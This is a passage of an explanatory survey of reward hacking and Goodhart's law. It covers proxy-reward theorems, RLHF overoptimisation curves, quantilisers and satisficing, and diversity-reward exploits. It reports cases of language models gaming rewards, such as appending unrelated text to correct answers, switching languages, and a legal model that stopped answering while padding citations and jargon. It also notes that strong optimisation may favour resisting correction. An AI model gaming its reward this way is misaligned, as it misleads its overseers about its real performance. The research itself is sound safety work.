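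Budgets and caps don't prevent the theorem from applying. A budget rules out some policies, but the theorem still applies if the remaining policies include any policy together with all its near neighbours. It applies even to a set containing only near-optimal policies. It doesn't apply to a planner that must choose from ten approved plans. Ten plans make 45 pairs, few enough for a committee to compare them all and check whether the proxy ranks any pair in the wrong order. The theorem would apply again if the planner could choose among those plans at random.

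The definition also treats a tiny reversal and a disastrous one alike. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it "particularly strict". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* partly develops a graded version for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the planner's predictions of the world are slightly wrong. It counts a reversal only if each of the two rankings favours its preferred policy by more than a tolerance ε.

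Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and the predicted chances of what happens next are off by at most 1 percentage point. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1 unit of total reward, planning is safe over an effective horizon of up to 11 steps. This limit matters for planners trained in simulators, as CAPTAIN was, but no equally simple formula exists for a reward that omits something.

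### Whether the result could be a catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how severe the harm can be. Their agent's designer fixes its reward in advance, and the reward depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximises that reward perfectly.

A result counts as catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold between two reference points. The *contemporary value* is what an agent achieves by acting without any information about the world or about human wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value* is what an agent achieves when it knows the world perfectly and pursues a reward unrelated to human wishes. If capable enough, such an agent may rearrange the world into something nobody can live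 in.

Their main theorem puts a minimum on how much information about human wishes the reward must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold. In bits, the minimum is

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here V is the threshold, v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

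If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the reward has to describe a long list of safe ones.

Half a megabyte is a small minimum, but more may be needed. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. They base these sizes on examples, not measurements. For the bracketed part to reach terabytes, v would have to be smaller than 1 divided by 2 to the power of a trillion, so arbitrary goals would have to score almost exactly zero almost every time.

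The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so someone who learned that shooting 50 starlings is bad would learn nothing about shooting 49. An extension groups outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell have the same value and the values of different cells are unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because if the outcomes in a cell are all possible or all impossible together, a cell is as hard to reach as a single outcome.

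This is the weakest step in the argument. A broad cell such as "most of the species survive" contains a vast number of outcomes, and in nearly every environment a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them. If so, p is close to 1 and the minimum shrinks to a few bits. The result is most worrying for goals where small differences between outcomes matter and follow no pattern a system could learn.

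A planner like CAPTAIN falls outside the theorem for another reason. If it pursued an arbitrary reward, it would protect a strange selection of land, and wildlife would fare about as well as under random choice. The primordial and contemporary values would then be too close together for a threshold to lie between them. The gap between them would widen if the planner could also drain wetlands, release animals or change the figures it reports.

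Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer supplies, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than the contemporary value, provided the agent's uninformed options sometimes differ in how good they are. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the amount, and finding a safe amount of optimisation for a given proxy is a separate problem.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since found fault with reference points like the primordial value, because they depend on a guess about what a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do. The researchers used a definition of this type in an early version of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), but replaced it with two values that need no such guess. The *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as they are. The *orthogonal value* is the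 value of the course of events with the simplest description among those unrelated to human wishes.

An outcome can be catastrophic without being the worst possible. In the computer game Minecraft, players build cities out of blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or empty air, which would be a catastrophe because it would destroy buildings that people spent years on. That is still much better than the worst case, in which a malicious agent builds the city that the player most detests.

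A result is η-catastrophic if it covers at least a fraction η of the distance from the baseline down to the orthogonal value. In the four-group reserve, suppose that utility would stay at 2.20 without the planner, and that the orthogonal value is −9.21, the utility of bare ground with every group at 0.1. The last row of the table, at −1.88, is then about 0.36-catastrophic. Knocking over a vase would score close to zero. The definition gives researchers a scale for comparing results, but it doesn't predict where any particular system will fall on that scale.

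The strongest claim in this area is Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson, who use this name for the claim in *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024), take no position on whether it is true. They identify the features a formal model would need to help evaluate the arguments for it, and conclude that each feature makes the model much more complicated.

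Testing the claim may therefore be extremely hard, whether or not the danger is real. The simple models above rely on shortcuts, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a conflict over resources and the theorem about bits assumes unrelated outcomes. A model without such shortcuts would need a realistic account of what an extremely capable system could do, and nobody has such a system to check that account against.

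## Deciding how hard a score may be pushed

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proved that some limited amount of optimisation helps, but they did not show how much. The right amount depends on the errors in the score, especially how often very large errors occur.

### Picking the best of many plans

Suppose software draws up 1,000 plans for the reserve and scores each one. A plan's score is its true value plus an error. The true values and the errors each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. A plan's error is independent of its true value.

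The highest of the 1,000 scores is then about 4.6 on average, and the plan with that score is worth about 2.3. Values and errors have the same spread, so each accounts for half of any score on average. The board was still right to pick the highest-scoring plan, and it would do better by searching more widely. The highest-scoring of a million plans scores about 6.9 on average and is worth about 3.4.

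Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A survey that is usually accurate but occasionally counts the same flock forty times has errors like this. A standard example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled here to keep its standard deviation at 1. With this distribution, an error above 7 occurs about once in 1,700 plans, compared with about once in 800 billion for normal errors.

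| Score of a plan | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest of 1,000 scores is typically about 7, and a plan with that score is worth about 0.6. The highest of a million scores is typically about 67, and a plan with that score is worth about 0.06. Higher scores indicate better plans up to a score of about 3, and worse plans beyond that.

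A score of 7 is rare, and the likeliest way to reach it depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, a value of 3.5 and an error of 3.5 are about 200,000 times likelier to occur together than an average value and an error of 7. With the heavy-tailed errors, an average value and an error of 7 are about 30 times likelier than the even split, so the winning plan's score is mostly error.

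### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this model for several kinds of goal and error. It works out the correlation between score and goal among the top fraction α of candidates by score. Under the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to zero and pushing the score further is useless, while under the *strong* form it turns negative and pushing further does harm.

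| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly, and the goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of unselected candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
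| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The correlation turns negative |

If errors follow an exponential distribution, each fixed increase in size makes an error rarer by a constant factor. Under a power law, the chance falls by a constant factor only each time the size doubles, so large errors become rare much more slowly.

This difference explains the second and third rows. To get over a cutoff, a poor candidate needs a bigger error than a good one. If errors are exponential, the expected overshoot is the same for both, so among those that pass, a higher score is no further evidence of quality. If errors follow a power law, the expected overshoot grows with the size of the error needed, so poor candidates tend to land further above the cutoff than good ones.

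El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb. If the score and the goal have a correlation of ρ across ordinary candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, the smallest safe selection is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is too strict for some of the paper's own cases. With normally distributed errors the goal never falls, and in an example with power laws on both sides, harm began only when selecting about one in four million candidates. The rule is best read as a warning that a high correlation among ordinary candidates is weak evidence about the very best scorers.

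These cases assume that errors are unrelated to the goal. If they are related, the results can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the worst outcomes have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

Errors also become harder to predict when a system changes the thing it is scored on. In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang scored 100,000 versions of a content recommender with a test that underestimated how far recommendations shift users' tastes. Test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction. But the version with the best test score had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this toy example as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

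### Why staying near a base model may not be enough

Chatbot developers face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, the chatbot before this training.

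The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the base model. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new model than under the base model. For example, a system that samples 1,000 answers from the base model and always gives the highest-scoring one has a KL divergence of about 5.9.

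*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty's protection depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true value. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

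A made-up example shows how a policy can gain a large reward while staying close to the base model in KL divergence. Suppose the chance that the reward model's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for answers from the base model. An error above a million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy gives such an answer once in every 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.03, because the logarithm of the increase in likelihood is modest and is multiplied by the small share of answers affected.

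The trick doesn't work when errors are normally distributed. Giving answers with an error of 10 once in 1,000 would add only 0.01 to the average reward and would require more divergence, about 0.05. Improving all the answers a little would earn the same reward with far less divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for the extreme scores of real reward models and found them consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about the models they measured, but they point out that heavy tails are common in other settings, so future sources of reward may have them.

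### Measured curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would be very expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate it, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

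They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model and how much data it learned from. Under the formulas, both curves rise, peak and fall. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses the whole gain at twice that d. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses the whole gain at about 2.7 times that d. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

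Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise, so divergence alone can't be used to compare optimisation pressure across methods. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but peaked at a similar divergence and showed a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty could limit optimisation in these experiments, but at a given divergence it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score.

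The downturn also appears in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the known tendency to reward long answers didn't remove the downturn and may have made it worse.

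*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the peak depends on the feedback, treating the divergence as a budget K. True reward at first grows like the square root of K, then falls once K passes some value K\*. The proxy learns from a limited number of annotator comparisons, so K\* must depend on that number, and a budget that suits one dataset may be too large for another. Such measurements seem to be rare for the largest current models. A developer would do better to measure a curve for its own model than to borrow constants fitted in 2022.

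All these curves are weakened by using another model in place of human judgement. If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistakes, the downturn will appear later or milder than it would if people judged the outputs.

### How often the downturn appears

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same downturn in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world, they mixed a random true reward with another random reward in varying proportions to make proxies, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows the effect isn't confined to language models, but the figure depends on how they generated the proxies and can't serve as an estimate for real systems.

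Their explanation treats policies as points and rewards as directions. Suppose the reserve has four volunteer days a week and uses one on hedges and one on ponds. The proxy gives 2 points for a hedge day and 1 for a pond day, but the true values are 1 for a hedge day and 2 for a pond day. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to add hedge days and pond days in the ratio 2 to 1. Doing this until all four days are in use also raises the true value, from 3 to 5.67. After that, the proxy can rise only if volunteers move from ponds to hedges. Moving them all to hedges raises the proxy to its maximum of 8 but lowers the true value to 4.

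In general, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Inside it, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. At a face, the optimiser has to move along the surface, which may lower the true reward. Each new face bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as the proxy is optimised harder. The risk is lower when the angle between the rewards is small.

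This leads to a stopping rule in which the designer supplies a bound θ on the angle between proxy and true reward, and training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. In the volunteer example, the angle is about 37 degrees, whose sine is 0.6. The proxy rises at that maximum rate until the days run out, then at 0.32 of it. Since 0.32 is below 0.6, the rule stops the search at the peak of 5.67.

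The rule prevented every downturn in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it also lost reward by stopping early. It guards against a fall in any reward within the angle θ, although most of those rewards would have kept rising. If the volunteer proxy had been perfect, stopping there would have given a value of 6.33 instead of 8. The average loss in the experiments was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding the downturn is essential.

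The guarantee also fails if the estimate of θ is too small. The paper suggests estimating θ by comparing the proxy with expert judgement on a sample of cases. The rule also requires an estimate of how often each policy visits each situation, which takes a lot of work and is imprecise in large worlds.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A designer who can't estimate the angle may still know how the score performs on familiar behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from an earlier definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under that definition, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions produced by a trusted *reference policy*, such as the way human managers run the reserve.

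Laidlaw and colleagues' method maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √(1 − r²) × √χ². For each action a policy might take, the squared difference between how often it and the reference policy take that action is divided by how often the reference policy does. χ² (chi-squared) is the sum of these values, so doing something that trusted managers almost never do incurs a very large penalty. In the chatbot example, where a policy gave a one-in-10¹⁸ answer once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence was 0.03 but χ² would be about 10¹².

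Liu and colleagues replace the single proxy with every reward that has a correlation of r with it, and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. They prove that, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the gain in true reward is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain in proxy reward. If g is 1 and χ² is 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. With a correlation of 0.4 the formula gives −0.52, so the same policy could be worse than the managers' own.

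They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a small language-model task. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and was competitive on true reward. The better worst-case results are expected, because the method maximises the worst case. More convincingly, in the traffic and pandemic tasks it also had a higher average and less variation over 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at many levels of correlation.

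There is no principled way to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The correlation also carries no information about actions the reference policy never takes. In theory the penalty for those actions is unlimited, but the software has to estimate it, and policies trained with the older method still took such actions when the estimate was poor. The approach can also be too cautious, because some of the worst-case rewards may be ones nobody would hold. Restricting these rewards to combinations of known features helps, unless the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

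### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Another approach lowers a reward where there is reason to doubt it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several estimators of each action's value and divides their average by

1 + λ(α × disagreement among the estimators + β × disagreement among annotators),

where λ, α and β set how much the disagreements count. Suppose the annotators agree, and λ and α are both 1. An action worth 10 on average, with a disagreement of 4 among the estimators, then scores 2. An action worth 6 with a disagreement of 0.2 scores 5, so the agent prefers it.

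In a ten-by-ten grid with "trap" squares that gave a deceptive reward, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 rounds of training. The average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha presents the fall as intended, since most of the earlier reward came from the traps. But reaching the real goal gave a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent rarely reached it. It may have learned to avoid the traps without learning the task. The study is small, and its annotators were simulated.

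The method also assumes that people and models disagree most where the reward is most wrong. That can hold in a situation that is new to all of them, but it fails when they share a blind spot. For example, every estimator would agree that culling 50 starlings raises the Simpson index to 0.65. In Liu and colleagues' language-model task, combining several reward models brought only a limited gain in true reward over the reference policy.

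### Sampling from the better options, or settling for enough

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard a score is pushed without estimating the score's error. It takes a trusted source of actions, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source, so the expected harm from any cause can't grow by more than that factor. If human managers' plans end in disaster once in 10,000 times, plans picked from the top tenth will do so at most once in 1,000.

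With the heavy-tailed errors above, a random plan from the top tenth is worth about 1.3 on average, roughly twice the value of the top-scoring plan among 1,000. With normal errors it is worth about 1.2, roughly half the value of the top-scoring plan, so this caution loses value when the score is good. The guarantee is also no better than the trusted source. A quantiliser can't discover a plan that managers would never propose, and a system that makes 1,000 such choices, each with a one in 1,000 risk of disaster, will cause about one disaster on average.

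Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, urge AI developers to adopt it in place of optimisation. They define it as meeting several thresholds at once, without pursuing any single objective to the extreme or letting a surplus on one threshold make up for a shortfall on another. Their model is Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a picture of the economy with a social minimum that everyone should reach and environmental limits that nobody should exceed. They find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise economic output.

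This argument rests on plausibility rather than tests on trained systems. The heavy-tailed example gives it some support, because accepting the first plan that scores at least 3 yields an average value of about 1.3. But a threshold of 7 would yield about 0.5, so the threshold has to be set where the score is still reliable.

A threshold also doesn't correct for what the score omits. If the reserve's board required a Simpson index of at least 0.6, the cull would pass at 0.65 and the hedge would fail at 0.56. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable option a system should choose either, so an extreme plan that clears every threshold is as acceptable as a modest one unless the designers also limit how extreme a plan may be.

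### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

Each of these limits depends on a number that describes how the score relates to the true objective, such as θ, r or the threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know such numbers in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle.

A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because its capacity, training data and computing time are all limited. The objective is itself only a proxy for the goal the developers intend. How the error, meaning the gap between proxy and goal, behaves under stronger optimisation depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error. Maier and colleagues cite El-Mhamdi and Hoang on this point, and also a 2025 result by Majka and El-Mhamdi on a "benign" case, in which the goal has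 a heavier tail than the error and optimisation stays useful. But nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure these tails to tell which case applies.

They consider the harmful case a plausible default, because human preferences have many dimensions and errors can grow along any that the proxy leaves out. They add that strong optimisation of autonomous systems favours keeping resources and resisting correction, so a developer who passes the breaking point may be unable to go back. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity.

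Their claim about prediction holds for the proxy score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the peak appeared only in the gold score, so a developer who watches only the proxy score will not see when the gold score starts to fall.

The step from "unknown" to "probably harmful" has weaker support. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, and true reward fell in only about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' artificial environments. But a light tail doesn't prove safety. Simple models with light-tailed errors unrelated to the goal predict that quality keeps rising, yet the quality of Gao and colleagues' language models eventually fell. This is probably because the errors are related to the goal, since training leads a model towards answers that the reward model misjudges.

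A developer who can't predict the breaking point can still notice it during optimisation. Occasional independent checks of the true objective, by people or by a measure not used in training, would have caught the peak in all the published curves. This works if the harm shows quickly and the developer can return to an earlier version. Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest where neither condition holds, as with a system that could hide its behaviour or change the world irreversibly before anyone checks.

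Their remedy has a similar problem. If nobody can find the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a safety margin is wide enough, and Karwowski and colleagues found that stopping early out of caution can lose much of the benefit. Developers would have to base the margin on how much harm an undetected failure would do and how soon an independent check could reveal one.

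## How exploitation shows in trained models

Anyone who pauses training to check a system has to know what exploitation looks like. Diversity indices are useful here too, because researchers now use versions of them to measure the variety of AI models' outputs, and sometimes to reward it.

### Diversity scores for AI output

Ecologists' diversity formulas need a list of species and their shares, but a chatbot's answers don't come sorted into categories. The Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) solves this problem because it needs only a way to compare two outputs. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extends it to every order q.

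- Choose a function that rates how alike any two outputs are, from 0 to 1. For text, software usually turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares the lists.
- Put the similarities of all N outputs in a table and divide every entry by N.
- Compute the table's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These are numbers that split the table into independent components. For a suitable similarity function none is negative and they add up to 1, so they can play the part of species' shares.
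- Put them into the Hill formula, VS_q = (λ₁^q + λ₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q)).

The original Vendi Score is the case q = 1, again taken as a limit. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that if the outputs fall into groups, with identical outputs within each group and no similarity between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the outputs, so the score equals the Hill number.

The score also works when outputs don't form clear groups. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and score 1.22 at q = 1, so they count as slightly more than one output. The Leinster–Cobbold index also accounts for similarity but gives different values. At q = 2, it is 1 divided by the average similarity, while the Vendi Score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity.

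Researchers mostly use the score to describe a collection. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) applies it to sets of generated texts, where it runs from 1 for identical texts to M for M texts with nothing in common. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies it to training data containing up to 64 different problem-solving strategies. Adding strategies raised the score, but it stayed below the number of strategies because some overlap. The best models tended to come from data with higher scores, but performance did not always rise with the score.

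### Variety that nobody wants

Ten answers reach the highest possible Vendi Score, 10, when they have nothing in common. If all ten respond to the same question, most of them must then be off the subject.

A model can also gain a lot without going that far. Suppose it gives the same answer ten times and adds a random sentence to each copy, which lowers the similarity between any two copies from 1 to 0.7. One eigenvalue is then 0.73 and the other nine are 0.03.

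| Order q | Score of ten identical answers | Score with a random sentence added to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| ∞ | 1 | 1.4 |

Pasarkar and Dieng saw the same pattern in a test with coloured shapes. Making the members of a class less alike raised the low-order scores but changed the infinite-order score less. They recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates and an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders register rare kinds of output. This is good advice for describing a collection, but the low-order scores would be the easiest for an optimiser to raise with noise. That weakness matters because the scores are differentiable, so software can work out which small changes would raise them, and designers can build them directly into training.

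*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains language models to give varied answers, lists four ways to exploit a reward for diversity alone. A model can give answers that are irrelevant, malformed, needlessly long or different only on the surface.

Scores for quality alone can favour models that copy their training data. Pasarkar and Dieng compared several image-generating models and found that those whose images people could not tell from real ones tended to have memorised training images and produced near-copies of them. They therefore recommend measuring diversity and duplication alongside quality.

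### Training on quality and diversity together

Reinforcement learning for quality tends to make a language model repeat itself. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model four times for a shop that sells leather wallets, and it answered "Amazon" every time. Their method, DARLING, rewards both quality and variety.

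During training, the model generates eight answers to each prompt. A reward model scores each answer's quality, and a second model, trained on human judgements, classifies which answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. For example, if two of four jokes use the same pun, each differs from two of the other three and gets 2/3, while the remaining two jokes get 1. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity, after rescaling.

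Li and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 10,000 prompts. They used GPT-4o, another AI model, to judge how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers, and a separate benchmark to count how many of the trained model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

| Training reward | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.9% | 5.28 |
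| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept all of it and raised quality more. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with 2.95 distinct answers before training, 2.31 after training on quality alone and 4.26 after DARLING. Another AI model judged the quality, so some of the quality gain could reflect that model's biases. The results in competition mathematics are stronger evidence because software checks the answers. Averaged over four contests, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.9% of problems at the first attempt after DARLING, compared with 23.4% after training on correctness alone. Li and colleagues think the diversity reward made the model explore more approaches during training.

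The third row of the table shows results for a diversity reward based on wording instead of meaning. It rewards sequences of four words that appear in none of the other answers. In mathematics, the model trained with this reward solved 22.5% of problems at the first attempt, slightly fewer than with training on correctness alone. The model had often earned the diversity reward by writing in another language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. The diversity reward was multiplied by the correctness reward, which stops a wrong answer from earning anything for variety, but a correct answer with a paragraph of irrelevant text still gets full marks for correctness and extra for being unusual.

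Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, measure diversity with the determinant of a table of similarities between answers. The determinant is 0 when two answers are identical and largest when no two have anything in common. For two answers with similarity s, it is 1 − s². They compared this measure with the average distance between answers, which is Rao's quadratic entropy apart from a constant factor. Each trained model gave 100 recommendations of a city to visit.

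- The model trained on quality alone named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times.
- The model rewarded for average distance named four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville took 85 of the 100 places.
- The model rewarded for the determinant named eleven cities, with Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans taking 86 places.

In Hill numbers of order 1, those lists contain about 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 cities. The second result resembles the beetle example, where Rao's index was highest with only two species left. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation, that two widely separated clusters are enough to produce a large average distance. The determinant did better, although seven of its eleven cities appeared only once.

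### When diversity dominates the reward

Li and colleagues always paired diversity with quality in their main experiments, so these don't show what diversity alone would do. One of Chen and colleagues' settings comes close to showing this. Their reward adds the logarithm of the determinant to the quality score. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as two answers become identical, so they add a constant γ to the diagonal of the table to keep training stable. For two answers, the determinant becomes (1 + γ)² − s².

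The parameter γ sets how much reward a model gets for diversity. With γ = 1, two answers with nothing in common receive 0.29 more reward than two identical ones. With γ = 0.1, they receive 1.75 more. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of γ on a model trained to follow written instructions. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 69% to 83% without reducing the quality score, which went from 6.56 to 6.72. At γ = 0.1, the share of distinct sequences reached 96%, but the quality score fell to 3.44. A designer who tried only moderate settings would have had no warning of this drop.

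In the same study, a model learned to exploit its reward on school mathematics problems. When the quality reward depended only on the final answer, it solved the problem and then wrote something unrelated to raise its diversity reward. For example, after correctly working out that a girl had 110 coins, it added a multiple-choice question about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by how similar the response was to the question. The model then followed a correct answer about a man's lunch breaks with a new problem about how long the same man walks his dog.

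The exploit disappeared when they switched to a reward model that reads the whole response, but this left training vulnerable to that model's misjudgements. Other teams add restrictions. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions, because on hard problems variety is much easier to achieve than correctness. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives it only to answers above a quality threshold and adds penalties for excess length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. These restrictions should help against known exploits. But the response about the coins was correct, so the correctness rule would not have excluded it, and the cap would only have limited the reward for its padding.

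### A legal model that stopped answering

Training can inflate surface features such as diversity. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded a language model for three others: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal jargon terms (0.7) and length (0.3). The reward was the weighted sum of the three, each measured against the untrained model's typical output and capped. They used 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions, on topics such as hearsay and court jurisdiction, and told the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right.

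They tested the model on 320 questions that it had not seen in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a yes or no in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell entirely because the model had mostly stopped giving answers. It was more accurate on the questions it did answer, but this is weak evidence that it could still reason as well as before, because it is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54% to one correct answer out of five.

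Sahoo and Shenk also prove a proposition about why this happens. They assume that a model can write equally long text, with as many citations and as much jargon, whether or not it commits to an answer. A policy that never commits then gets at least as much reward as any policy with the same average surface features, and more than a policy that sometimes gives short answers, since a bare "Answer: Yes" scores poorly on all three features.

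The proof is simple, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's summary, which calls abstention the optimal response to such a reward. Under the assumption, a long response earns the same reward with or without an answer at the end, so the model has no incentive either to answer or to avoid answering, as long as the response stays long.

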